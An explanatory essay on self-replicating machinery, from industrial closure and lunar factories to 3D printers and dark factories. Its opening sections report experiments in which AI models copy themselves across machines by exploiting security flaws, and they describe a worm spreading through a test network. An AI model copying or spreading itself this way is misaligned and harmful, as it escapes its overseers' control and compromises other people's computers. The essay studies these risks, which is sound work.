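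The smaller and more successful Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. Air and colleagues ran the experiment once, starting the model on a rented machine in Canada. Copies then ran in turn on machines in the United States, Finland and India, each reached through a different kind of security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared all four machines, and each already held the address of the next. They stopped the experiment after the third copy, which was still working.

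Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge tested a prototype worm in 15 runs. In each run, they started one copy in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 of the machines, about 62 per cent, and its copies reached 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

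Individual attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm broke into a machine in 44 per cent of its attempts, and most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. Once inside, it installed a working copy 88 per cent of the time. If one copy failed, another could try the same machine later. If attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one success about 94 per cent of the time. But after a week the worm fully controlled only about 23 of the 33 machines, so retrying probably helped less than that. One likely reason is that copies of one model tend to fail at the same things.

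The network was also easy to attack, because every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main runs, the language model ran on a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided, so the worm copied its controlling program but not the model. In a separate test with processors attached to the target machines, the worm installed both in 22 of 32 attempts.

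Even in the full design, many copies could not run on their own. A small device without a processor that could run the model could still hold the controlling program, but it had to send its requests to a model on another infected machine.

The worm spread slowly for a worm, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly constant rate at first, then levelled off as only difficult machines remained. Growth would have accelerated if every copy had kept producing new copies at a steady rate.

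### Smaller computers

The Toronto worm's model needed an expensive graphics processor. Later in 2026, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked whether household devices would be enough (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). In their paper, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

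The researchers set up the TV boxes themselves. To test unaided spreading, they used eight simulated Android devices and GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work. As with Claude and Qwen, the stronger system spread a weaker one, in this case a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

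The devices also accepted outside commands without a password, so the results are an upper bound. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this in a passage quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), and add, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought replicators of this kind might then double in number every few days.

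The paper inspired Adrian Saxton to try a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that runs the lights in his house. He gave the model a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A program that has to set up an unfamiliar computer is likely to fail if it makes many mistakes like this.

In Anthropic's tests, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when copies passed notes about the problems they had solved to the next generation, 华尔街见闻 reports. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the accumulated notes.

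### What the programs add to the case for composition

Each of these systems combines a model with tools and a controlling program, which lets it do things that the model alone cannot. The clearest evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, whose worm used a fairly small model of a kind that earlier evaluations had judged too weak for this work. The model played several roles in turn, such as making a plan, checking it against past failures and carrying it out. Ordinary programs recorded what it had found and handled the routine steps.

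At first, the model kept making errors when it installed its own software. The researchers then packaged the installation into ready-made tools, so the model was needed only when something unusual went wrong. The worm reached its 88 per cent success rate with these tools. This is good evidence that narrow tools can make up for a model's weaknesses, at least after someone has worked out which tools it needs.

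It supports only the loose reading of the claim about narrow AI, because a language model still did the planning and dealt with the surprises. A worm like WannaCry can spread without any general component, but only among computers vulnerable to its fixed attacks. As with the five plants, narrow parts seem to be enough for software in predictable surroundings, while a more general component helps in unpredictable ones.

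These programs copied information onto computers that people had built, connected and supplied with power, and none of them made any hardware. The equivalent for the five plants would be copying the mine's control software to a second mine that somebody else had already dug and equipped.

The available hardware also limits how far such programs can grow. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model on Anthropic's TV boxes. Together, these devices would have about the computing power of 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Once copies filled all the devices, their number could grow only as fast as people bought more TV boxes, unless they improved their software or found better computers.

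A program spread across two million homes would be very hard to remove because there would be no central machine to switch off, but it would still stop if the electricity did. These experiments are therefore highly relevant to whether people could control a rogue program, but have very little bearing on whether machinery could operate without people.

### Robots that copy themselves

Robots have to reproduce a body as well as a program, and they have made much less progress than programs. The best-known example is a tower of cubes built at Cornell University. Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2005, in a paper also called *Self-Reproducing Machines*. Each cube is about the size of a fist and consists of two plastic halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal. Each contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, as Peter Weiss reported in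 *Science News*.

A robot made of four stacked cubes bends over, picks up a loose cube with its magnets and sets it down nearby. It repeats this until a second tower stands beside it. The first tower can't reach over another of its own height, so the new one helps to finish itself. The process takes about two and a half minutes, according to *Nature*'s caption, reprinted on the blog page *Robotics* (2005). People's only task during the process was to place fresh cubes at two feeding points. The robots also drew their power from contacts in the table, *The Engineer* noted.

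The cubes used at Cornell came with motors and processors, and each already contained the complete program for replication. Von Neumann's machine copies its own description, but the Cornell experimenters had done this step themselves when they programmed the cubes, so the robot only had to stack them. The robot did assemble a working machine of its own kind, although the hard parts of making one were finished before it started.

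The Cornell robot also needed its cubes in known positions. *Machines making other machines* (2005) reports a system without this limitation, built the same year by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its parts drifted on a cushion of air and met at random, rather like the parts around von Neumann's imagined machine. A short string of linked parts served as the pattern. When a loose part bumped into the string, electronics inside the parts determined whether it was the right kind, and it latched on or let go accordingly. This produced a second string in the same order. Like the Penroses' blocks, the string did nothing except get copied, and its parts were far more complex than the Penroses' plywood ones.

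A later group at MIT aimed for robots that would also be useful. In 2022 Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues described robots made from small standard blocks that can carry power and data. The robots move like inchworms over a structure of similar blocks and add to it. Because robot and structure use the same kind of block, the robots could in principle build more robots, or larger ones, when a job required them. The group wrote planning software to choose between these options. MIT said at the time that a fully autonomous version was years away.

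All of these machines assemble parts without making any. RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, makes parts but leaves the assembly to people. It melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers to form solid objects, including the plastic brackets and fittings of another RepRap. In 2008 one machine printed a full set of these parts. Soon after someone assembled the second machine, it printed a part for a third. The design was free for anyone to use, and the project estimated that about 4,500 machines existed within two and a half years.

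A RepRap can make brackets for a copy of itself, but it cannot make the motors, circuit boards, metal rods or heating element, and it cannot assemble the copy. Its owner buys those parts and spends many hours putting the machine together. RepRaps spread widely because thousands of hobbyists enjoyed doing this work.

The robots that have copied themselves for the most generations are made of living cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots, small clusters of cells from the frog *Xenopus*, could replicate in a dish. As they swam, they pushed loose stem cells into heaps, and after about five days the larger heaps became swimming clusters too. *Mind the matter* describes the offspring as similar to their parents in form and abilities. Using a computer search, the researchers found that C-shaped parents gathered cells better than spheres, and the lines these parents started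 lasted up to four generations. People moved the offspring to new dishes and provided fresh stem cells each time.

The frog cells supplied their own energy, stuck together unaided and grew the tiny hairs they swim with. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman explains that the team chose them because he found it extremely difficult to make a robot from lifeless material that does more than wiggle in place, and living material was an attractive short cut. Von Neumann warned against using whole organisms as parts, and a frog cell is closer to an organism than to one of his girders.

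Lipson later worked at Columbia University on machines that take in parts from their surroundings. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built from motorised bars that lengthen, shorten and join at their magnetic ends. The robots could add bars they found or took from other robots, and shed broken ones. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which helped it travel downhill faster. A group of machines would need both growth and repair to outlast its members, but these robots did not copy themselves or make the bars.

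### How the supplied parts compare

The table lists the systems that made copies, starting with those that received the most complete parts. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because a living cell is in some ways more complicated than a computer. The Penroses' blocks come last as the simplest case.

| System | Supplied ready-made | What the system copied | What people did during the run | Generations and success |
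|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan systems | A working computer, access to it and all the files | Model and controlling program | Nothing | Up to 9 successes in 10 trials; some copies made further copies |
| Palisade's Qwen models | Servers with suitable processors and a known flaw | Model and controlling program | Nothing in the longest chain | 3 generations; up to 33% success for the first copy |
| Toronto worm | 33 vulnerable machines and a shared model | Controlling program, with the model in a separate test | Nothing for seven days | 5.1 generations on average, 7 at most; 62% of machines reached |
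| Anthropic's test of GLM-5.2 | Eight simulated devices open to outside commands | A smaller model | Nothing | All eight devices in 4 of 5 trials |
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | Swimming clusters of cells | Moved offspring and added fresh cells | Up to 4 generations |
| Cornell cubes | Cubes with a motor, processor, magnets and program | A tower of four cubes | Placed cubes at two points | One copy shown, in about 2.5 minutes |
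| MIT strings | Parts with built-in electronics and latches | The order of parts in a short string | Supplied loose parts | A matching string |
| RepRap | Plastic, motors, circuit boards and metal rods | Its plastic parts | Bought the other parts and assembled everything | About 4,500 machines in two and a half years |
| Penrose blocks | Shaped blocks and a first linked pair | A pair of blocks | Shook the track | New pairs while blocks remained |

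The only systems in the table that copied themselves for several generations without help are programs, and they were given complete computers to run on. Systems that started from simpler parts either needed more human work or produced copies that could do less. A RepRap is a useful machine made partly from raw plastic, but a person has to build it. Penrose's blocks need only shaking to copy themselves, but a pair of blocks can't do anything else. No system in the table is a useful machine that copies itself from simple materials without human help.

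Self-copying robots have relied on ready-made parts partly because of what the experimenters wanted to study. A group studying assembly has good reason to buy its motors, and few laboratories have tried to start from anything simpler. The results therefore don't rule out copying from raw materials, but they are weak evidence that it can be done, because making the parts is most of the difficulty.

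The five plants need to both make parts and assemble them, which these robots have only done separately. The Cornell tower assembles modules but can't make them, while a RepRap makes some of its own parts and needs someone else to put them together. An assembling robot next to a printer could do some of what neither can do alone, which is a very simple form of composition. But the pair would still need deliveries of motors, magnets and chips, which none of the machines in the table has made.

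## How much of itself an industrial system can make

Closure, the second of the five steps, requires a system to make every part, tool and material it contains. The robots and printers built so far are a long way from this, since they all need deliveries of finished parts or prepared materials. Even an industry that made 95 per cent of itself couldn't grow without its suppliers, and the missing 5 per cent would probably include the hardest things to make.

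### Matter, energy and information

In *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory*, Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide closure into three parts. A system has matter closure if it can process and shape materials in every way its own construction requires. It has energy closure if it can supply enough energy, in the right form, for this work, and information closure if it can direct all the work itself. For the five plants, matter closure includes the rubber in the conveyor belts, energy closure includes a power station, and information closure includes the control programs and the computers that run them. A closed system still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them itself.

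The system must be able to make every part in the quantity and at the speed it needs. If the machine shop can grind the chip plant's lenses but takes two years to make a lens that lasts one year, the chip plant will still stop.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked for years on self-replicating machinery for the Moon. In a set of slides, Ellery says that energy closure requires the system to generate more energy than it uses, and that information closure requires its specification not to exceed its capacity to store and process information. Using the same few parts for several jobs shortens the specification. An electric motor, for example, can double as a flywheel that stores energy.

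A plant can supply all the finished goods its users need and still lack closure. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models a plant on another world that takes 122.8 tonnes of imported machinery to set up and makes 100 tonnes of goods a year. At full output its users import no finished goods, but the plant still needs 10 tonnes of imported ingredients and about 6 tonnes of replacement parts and other support each year. These deliveries are 84 per cent less than if all the goods were imported, but the plant would stop without them.

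### What the missing parts cost

Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 95 per cent of its own mass, so that each copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. That means 1,023 new factories and 5,115 tonnes of imports. The tenth doubling alone takes 2,560 tonnes, slightly more than the first nine together. In general, if *m* is the mass of a factory, *c* the share it makes and *N* the final number of factories, then

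imports = (1 − *c*) × *m* × (*N* − 1)

| Share the factory makes | Imports per copy | Imports to grow from 1 to 1,024 factories |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 5,115 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes |
| 100% | none | none |

Unless closure is complete, growth depends on the supplier. If the supplier can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, the 95 per cent factories can add only ten copies a year between them, however many already exist. If each factory lasts twenty years, their number levels off at about 200, because the ten built each year then only replace the ten that wear out. The supplier could also stop the growth at any time by halting deliveries, although the existing factories would keep running until their imported parts wore out.

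Percentages by mass are a poor measure of how hard a factory's imports are to replace. A factory that imported 5 tonnes of gravel could probably find another source, but if it imported 5 tonnes of processors, only a few plants in the world might be able to supply them.

### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the best-known design for an industry that copies itself, which came out of a 1980 NASA summer study. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Robots would unpack it, level the ground and use concentrated sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would then dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in soil. A chemical section would separate the soil into useful elements, a fabrication section would cast and cut parts, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines.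 Other robots would install these machines around the edge, so the factory would grow outwards as a disc under a roof of solar cells.

Unpacking would take a year. After that, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, using about 1.7 megawatts of power, or roughly 540 megajoules per kilogram of new factory.

These figures are less certain than they look. Freitas and Zachary say they picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and partly because some of the equipment, such as the acid plants that extract elements from soil, could not shrink much further. They chose the one-year copying time for similar reasons, then checked whether rough estimates for the components were consistent with both numbers. Their power estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They call the design a proof of principle, which seems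 fair.

Freitas and Zachary cite a closure estimate of 90 to 96 per cent, but it comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing systems that did not copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Nobody made a complete list of the lunar factory's parts and showed that it could produce each one.

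### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Part of the difficulty is chemical. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For any element *n*, the amount is

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction that the process recovers. Suppose copper makes up 1 per cent of the factory and 0.01 per cent of the soil, and the process recovers 93 per cent of it. The factory needs 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0001), or about 108 kilograms of soil, for each kilogram of factory. If it extracts every element from the same soil, the total is the largest *R*ₙ, so one rare element can determine how much soil the factory has to dig.

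They did the calculation for three different mixtures of elements.

| What the factory consists of | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture that American industry used in 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler mixture, based on American use of non-fuel minerals in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own mixture | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90 per cent closure. Almost all the digging beyond that was for the last few per cent. A 100-tonne copy made with the first mixture would take about 298,000 tonnes of soil, compared with 4,500 tonnes for the lunar factory's mixture. A designer can therefore make closure much easier by avoiding rare elements.

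Earth has concentrated ores, so the five plants would have less trouble with the chemistry. But the ores are in different places, so the plants would need more transport. Having the right elements doesn't guarantee the right parts, since a factory with plenty of iron may still be unable to make a ball bearing.

Tools cause the other difficulty. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) treats near-total closure as the most critical issue in self-replication, and includes all the tools needed to make the components. Those tools have parts too, and making these takes further tools. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *k* new kinds that are not yet on the list. If *k* stays the same from one round to the next, the full list has

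1,000 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *k*)

kinds of part. That is 2,000 if *k* is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9 and 100,000 if it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the list never ends, which Freitas and Zachary give as the condition under which closure is impossible.

In practice *k* should fall as the list grows, because a new machine tool mostly contains bolts, bearings and motors already on the list. Designers can also lower *k* by choosing parts that existing machines can make. They would find a gap, add a machine to fill it, and then look for the gaps that machine creates. This is roughly the reverse of the algorithm for finding autocatalytic sets, which deletes processes until no gaps remain. The list must end somewhere, because the world economy makes all its own equipment, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

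### Starting crude and working up

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a later plan for the Moon, would start with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself instead of a complete factory. The equipment includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would operate by remote control.

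This equipment would build a second generation that is worse than the first. The newer machines' parts would be made of poor alloys, so they would have to be about 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare these machines to those of the 1700s, and expect later generations to advance to modern technology in a few decades. Most of that technology already exists, but engineers would have to learn how to adapt it to the Moon. In the early stages, they would also send equipment from Earth that the lunar machines could not yet make.

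The main imports would be electronics. In the plan, the third generation of industry makes 90 per cent of its electronics, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. The fourth generation uses chips from Earth to build lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. The fifth generation makes chips on the Moon.

With generations two years apart, the lunar industry could end up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots from a total of 41 tonnes landed. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first shipment, or 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of the 40,000 tonnes had to come from Earth, the industry would need to import 2,000 tonnes, nearly fifty times the 41 tonnes planned. Metzger and colleagues therefore think a growing industry must eventually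 make even its smallest chips, although they weigh very little.

However, the plan doesn't show that the industry could do this. Metzger and colleagues entered the shares of electronics into a spreadsheet as targets, and the later generations are simple extrapolations from the first. The spreadsheet doesn't break a lithography machine into parts and check that the previous generation could make each one. Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough. It is useful for working out what would follow from closure, but is weak evidence that closure is possible.

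They also assume great progress in robotics, though perhaps less than one might expect. By the end, the robots would need "mouse-level" ability, meaning they could improve at a task through simple positive and negative feedback. This resembles the strict reading of the claim about narrow AI, except that people on Earth would do much of the thinking while the industry grew.

### Printed motors and simple electronics

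Most studies so far are paper designs, but Ellery has also tried to make some of the difficult parts, beginning with electric motors, which almost every factory machine needs. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes making a motor's parts by three different methods. The core came from plastic filament containing iron particles, the permanent magnets from magnetic powder that a printer bound together in layers, and the coils from layers of copper. The motor worked, but poorly, because the printed coils could not pack enough copper into the space. People also supplied the prepared materials and assembled the motor by hand.

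Electronics have proved harder. Ellery considers it impractical to make solid-state electronics, including chips, from lunar materials. He proposes vacuum tubes instead, which control a current of electrons inside an evacuated container and need only a handful of materials, all available on the Moon. But a conventional processor made of tubes would take up too much room. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed about 27 tonnes, more than a quarter of the mass of NASA's whole seed factory. Ellery would therefore build neural networks directly as analogue circuits. When he wrote *To evolve or not to evolve*, he had nearly finished the motors but had not yet printed a vacuum tube.

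*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) discusses Ellery's lunar designs and concludes that closure favours "simplicity over sophistication". It assumes a 20-tonne factory module with a 2-megawatt nuclear reactor. That is more power than NASA's design used for a factory five times as heavy, so a lighter factory doesn't necessarily need less power. Full matter closure would also require material from asteroids.

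An ordinary type of desktop 3D printer can now make more of its own working parts than the RepRap could. Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues (2025), in *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, printed a motor, a memory and a solenoid, which is a coil that produces movement. The solenoid matched a conventional one. Their control system works like a player piano. A printed strip with open and blocked cells moves past a row of switches, and the pattern sets the speed and direction of each motor. This avoids microprocessors, which 3D printers can't yet make. It also wastes power, because the control circuit uses at least as much energy as the motor when the motor runs at half speed.

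These are important parts of a self-copying printer, but Minnick and colleagues still started with prepared plastic, solder paste and magnetic material. Their memory, which holds 1,639 bits per gram, also shows how simple parts can make information closure harder. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a description of the NASA factory would take 272 billion bits, which would fit on a cheap memory stick but would weigh about 166 tonnes in this form, more than the factory. The magnetic memory that Minnick and colleagues are developing would still weigh about 50 tonnes at its theoretical density.

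*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) presents a theoretical design for something like a self-copying workshop. It divides von Neumann's constructor and copier into small machines that each do one job. With eight types of building block, the system has 19 machines: seven sorters, eight recyclers, and one machine each for making sticks, copying, decoding and building. Most would contain about 120 blocks. The design illustrates the strict reading well because every part is extremely narrow. But it treats the blocks as its basic units, so it leaves out most of the work of mining, smelting and making parts.

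### What a chip plant needs

Chips are the hardest test of closure for the five plants. A chip plant builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, one layer at a time. For each patterned layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines wash away part of the film, then etch the exposed surface, add metal to it, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps.

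| What the plant needs | What the system must therefore also make |
|---|---|
| Lithography | Lenses or mirrors, light sources, masks that carry the patterns, very precise moving tables, and the chips that control them |
| Pure silicon and chemicals | Purification plants, light-sensitive films, acids, gases, and containers that don't contaminate them |
| Clean rooms | Fine filters, fans, sealed wall materials, purified water, and instruments that count dust particles |
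| Spare parts | Vacuum pumps, seals, valves, heaters, quartz tubes and sensors |

Each item in the right-hand column needs its own factory, or at least its own machine. A vacuum pump needs bearings, special oil and finely machined metal. A seal may need a rubber that doesn't react with any of the chip plant's gases, and making that rubber requires a chemical plant. Spare parts are easy to forget because a new chip plant can run for a while without them. Metzger and colleagues account for some of the construction with 80 tonnes of building equipment and 10 tonnes of metal reinforcement for their dust-free laboratories, but that is a small part of the list.

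No single country makes everything a plant needs to produce the most advanced chips; only the world economy as a whole does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print these chips, and it buys the mirrors for them from Zeiss in Germany.

Older chips would be much easier to make. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, with features about 10 micrometres wide. Plants of that time still needed pure silicon, masks and clean rooms, but they used fewer parts and simpler light sources, and could tolerate more dust. A chip like the 4004 can run a simple machine, and somewhat later ones can control a lathe or a furnace. Metzger and colleagues expect early lunar chips to have far fewer transistors than those from Earth and still be adequate for the work.

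Simple chips could not practically run a large general AI model. Intel's 1993 Pentium could do at most about 66 million calculations a second, while an Nvidia H100 does about a thousand trillion of the lower-precision calculations that AI models use. Matching one H100 would take very roughly 15 million Pentiums and more than 200 megawatts, over a hundred times the power of NASA's lunar factory. Smaller models need less computing power, but even the cheap TV boxes that Anthropic's researchers used have chips far more advanced than a Pentium.

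The two readings of the claim about narrow AI therefore face difficulties at different steps. On the strict reading, closure is easier because narrow controllers can run on simple chips, but the system may be unable to handle unexpected problems. On the loose reading, a general model can handle more of these problems, but the system must then make the advanced chips the model needs. It could stockpile these chips and use them for years, but it would eventually have to make more.

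### A compact replicator or a large network

Most of these designs try to fit everything into one factory or workshop. Metzger and colleagues prefer a network of specialised sites, and avoid calling it a "self-replicator" because no complete set of machines ever copies itself in one place. For example, one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon and send them wherever robots were being built. They point out that businesses and industries on Earth depend on each other in the same way.

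A network needs less machinery than a set of compact replicators because its sites can share a chip plant. Suppose a chip plant weighs 10,000 tonnes and can supply 1,000 sites, each with 100 tonnes of other machinery. The smallest network or compact replicator with closure weighs 10,100 tonnes. A compact replicator has to build another 10,100 tonnes for every copy, including a chip plant that the copy will hardly use. A network can add 999 more sites, at 100 tonnes each, before it needs more chip capacity, as long as it can replace the first plant before it wears out. At 1,000 sites, the network weighs 110,000 tonnes, and 1,000 compact replicators weigh about 10 million.

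The drawbacks of the network are that it needs transport and depends on a few sites. If its only chip plant burns down, all 1,000 sites eventually run out of chips, whereas each compact replicator could keep working alone. People who wanted to stop the network would also know which sites to target. A compact replicator would be harder to stop once it had spread, but it is much harder to build because it needs every capability at a small scale.

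In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that manufacturing with molecule-sized machines can grow exponentially without the tiny self-copying machines that people had feared might escape and multiply. A factory can make the parts of another factory while remaining fixed in place and dependent on outside supplies and instructions.

A factory that needs refined chemicals from a pipe can't spread unchecked through a forest. But if other automated plants in the economy refine the chemicals, lay the pipe and send the instructions, the whole network could reproduce itself even though no single factory could. A search for a dangerous self-copying machine would then miss the network. The five plants are a small version of such a network, since each is safe on its own only because it depends on the other four.

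### Whether only evolution can do it

Blair Fix (2023), a scientist who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, doubts that anyone could design self-sustaining machinery. He compares AI with people, who need a supply chain to get food and a metabolism to digest it. Human metabolism developed through billions of years of trial and error, and it works without people understanding it. AI systems imitate the conscious part of human thought, but people design their hardware, supply their power and do their repairs. Fix writes that if people stopped maintaining the computers behind ChatGPT and cut the power, its intelligence would last a few seconds at best.

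He concedes that machines might learn to sustain and copy themselves, but he sees no evidence that anything except long evolution can produce a self-sustaining body. There are far more ways for matter to fall apart than to keep itself going. His best suggestion for making artificial life is to design a cell and let it evolve for a billion years, though he expects it would more likely die out.

An economy with people in it already reproduces its own capital. Nearly all the machines of 1900 are gone, and the economy has replaced them many times over with machines it made. Freitas and Zachary note that the machines that make all other machines are themselves among the world's machines, and that a machine economy with people living in it can also self-replicate. Industry did not need steel mills to evolve from cells, and it does not need the self-healing circuits that Fix asks to see, because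 it can replace a broken circuit with a new one.

Fix could answer that people keep the economy alive, and that people did evolve. This is a good answer, because the world economy shows only that a set of machines can make all its own parts when people help. Matter closure is therefore possible at that scale, but machines may not be able to take over the help. Much of industry also developed through trial and error, and no one understands all of it, which fits Fix's view that competence often comes without understanding. But people have recorded much of the result in drawings, recipes and programs, which machines can copy without repeating the centuries of trial and error. They can't copy what nobody has written down, such as how a technician knows from the sound of a pump that a bearing is about to fail.

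## Which production work still needs people

Full automation, the third of the five steps, requires every link in the production chain to work without people. Firms have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, so the work they still pay people to do is a fair guide to what is hard to automate. In late 2026, that work was mostly repair, setup, construction and handling awkward objects, along with a surprising amount of ordinary assembly.

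### One robot from ore to delivery

The company 1X builds NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in Hayward, California. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), machines wind spooled copper into motor coils and do every later step up to the finished actuator, the unit that moves a joint. People then assemble the joints, the limbs and the complete robot. The main computer uses an Nvidia chip, so production also depends on a chip plant.

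The table follows a robot of this kind. Practice varies a lot, and the two middle columns describe the more automated mines and factories.

| Link | What machines do alone | What machines do under supervision | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Run conveyors and pumps | Drill, and haul ore in driverless trucks and trains | Load explosives, repair machinery, open new pits |
| Smelting and refining | Hold temperatures and flows steady | Charge and empty furnaces | Reline furnaces, clear blockages |
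| Making motors | Wind coils, shape steel cores, join the parts | Check quality | Set up and repair the line |
| Making chips | Carry wafers between machines and process them | Schedule work, look for defects | Install and service the machines |
| Assembly | Solder, insert parts that always fit the same way | Bring parts to the line | Assemble joints, limbs and the whole robot |
| Delivery and service | Sort standard parcels | Drive lorries on a few routes | Load odd-shaped goods, repair robots |

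Almost every row of the table lists repair in the last column. At iron ore mines in Western Australia, operators in Perth watch over driverless trucks more than a thousand kilometres away, but mechanics still fly out to service them. The table also leaves out most of the supply chain. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, had to approve hundreds of suppliers before it could raise production, and each has suppliers of its own.

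### Factories that run in the dark

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the floor. The idea predates the current wave of AI. The Japanese company Fanuc opened its first fully automated line in 2001, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, and by 2003 its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day.

Fanuc's robots are good but limited evidence for the strict reading of the claim about narrow AI, because they had no general competence and still assembled machines like themselves. But people had designed the line, and the plant needed deliveries and, eventually, servicing. A month is a long time for a factory to run unattended, but it is very short compared with the life of an industry.

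Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is a more recent example. The company says that machines do all of the "key processes", though New Atlas noticed a few people in the control room. The whole production line is 81 per cent automated, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, and people still do supervision and maintenance. Both figures can be true if maintenance doesn't count as a key process, but a factory can't keep running without it. In 2024 Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robot technicians, according to IMPO's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*, so some of the labour moved from making phones to maintaining the machines.

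Phones also suit this kind of factory unusually well because the plant makes ten million a year. Siemens, which sells software for lights-out factories, says these factories are easy to set up for a standard product on a fixed schedule but harder to set up as products grow more complex and varied. A self-reproducing industry mostly has to make varied products. The five plants might need thousands of bearings a year but only two or three furnaces and one new ore crusher. Few firms would build an automated line for a machine they make twice a year, and people assemble much of this equipment by hand.

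### Robots that help to build robots

Several companies now use humanoid robots in the factories that make them. At a plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou in September 2026, they unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At 1X's Hayward factory, which employs more than 200 people, NEO robots stock parts for the technicians and do simple warehouse work. Figure attributes its faster production to better assembly lines, stricter checks on parts, and software that links more than 150 workstations. Humanoids have not taken over the assembly of humanoids in any of these factories, and mostly bring things to the people who do it.

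Production figures need some care, because companies often announce a factory's planned capacity long before it produces anything like that number.

| Company | Target or stated capacity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1X | 10,000 robots a year, rising to 100,000 by the end of 2027 | 17,000 motors made by April 2026 |
| Figure | 12,000 a year from its first line | Over 350 of its third-generation robots delivered |
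| UBTECH | Over 10,000 a year at Liuzhou | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened |
| PrimeBOT | 240 a day | 10,000th robot made in November 2026 |

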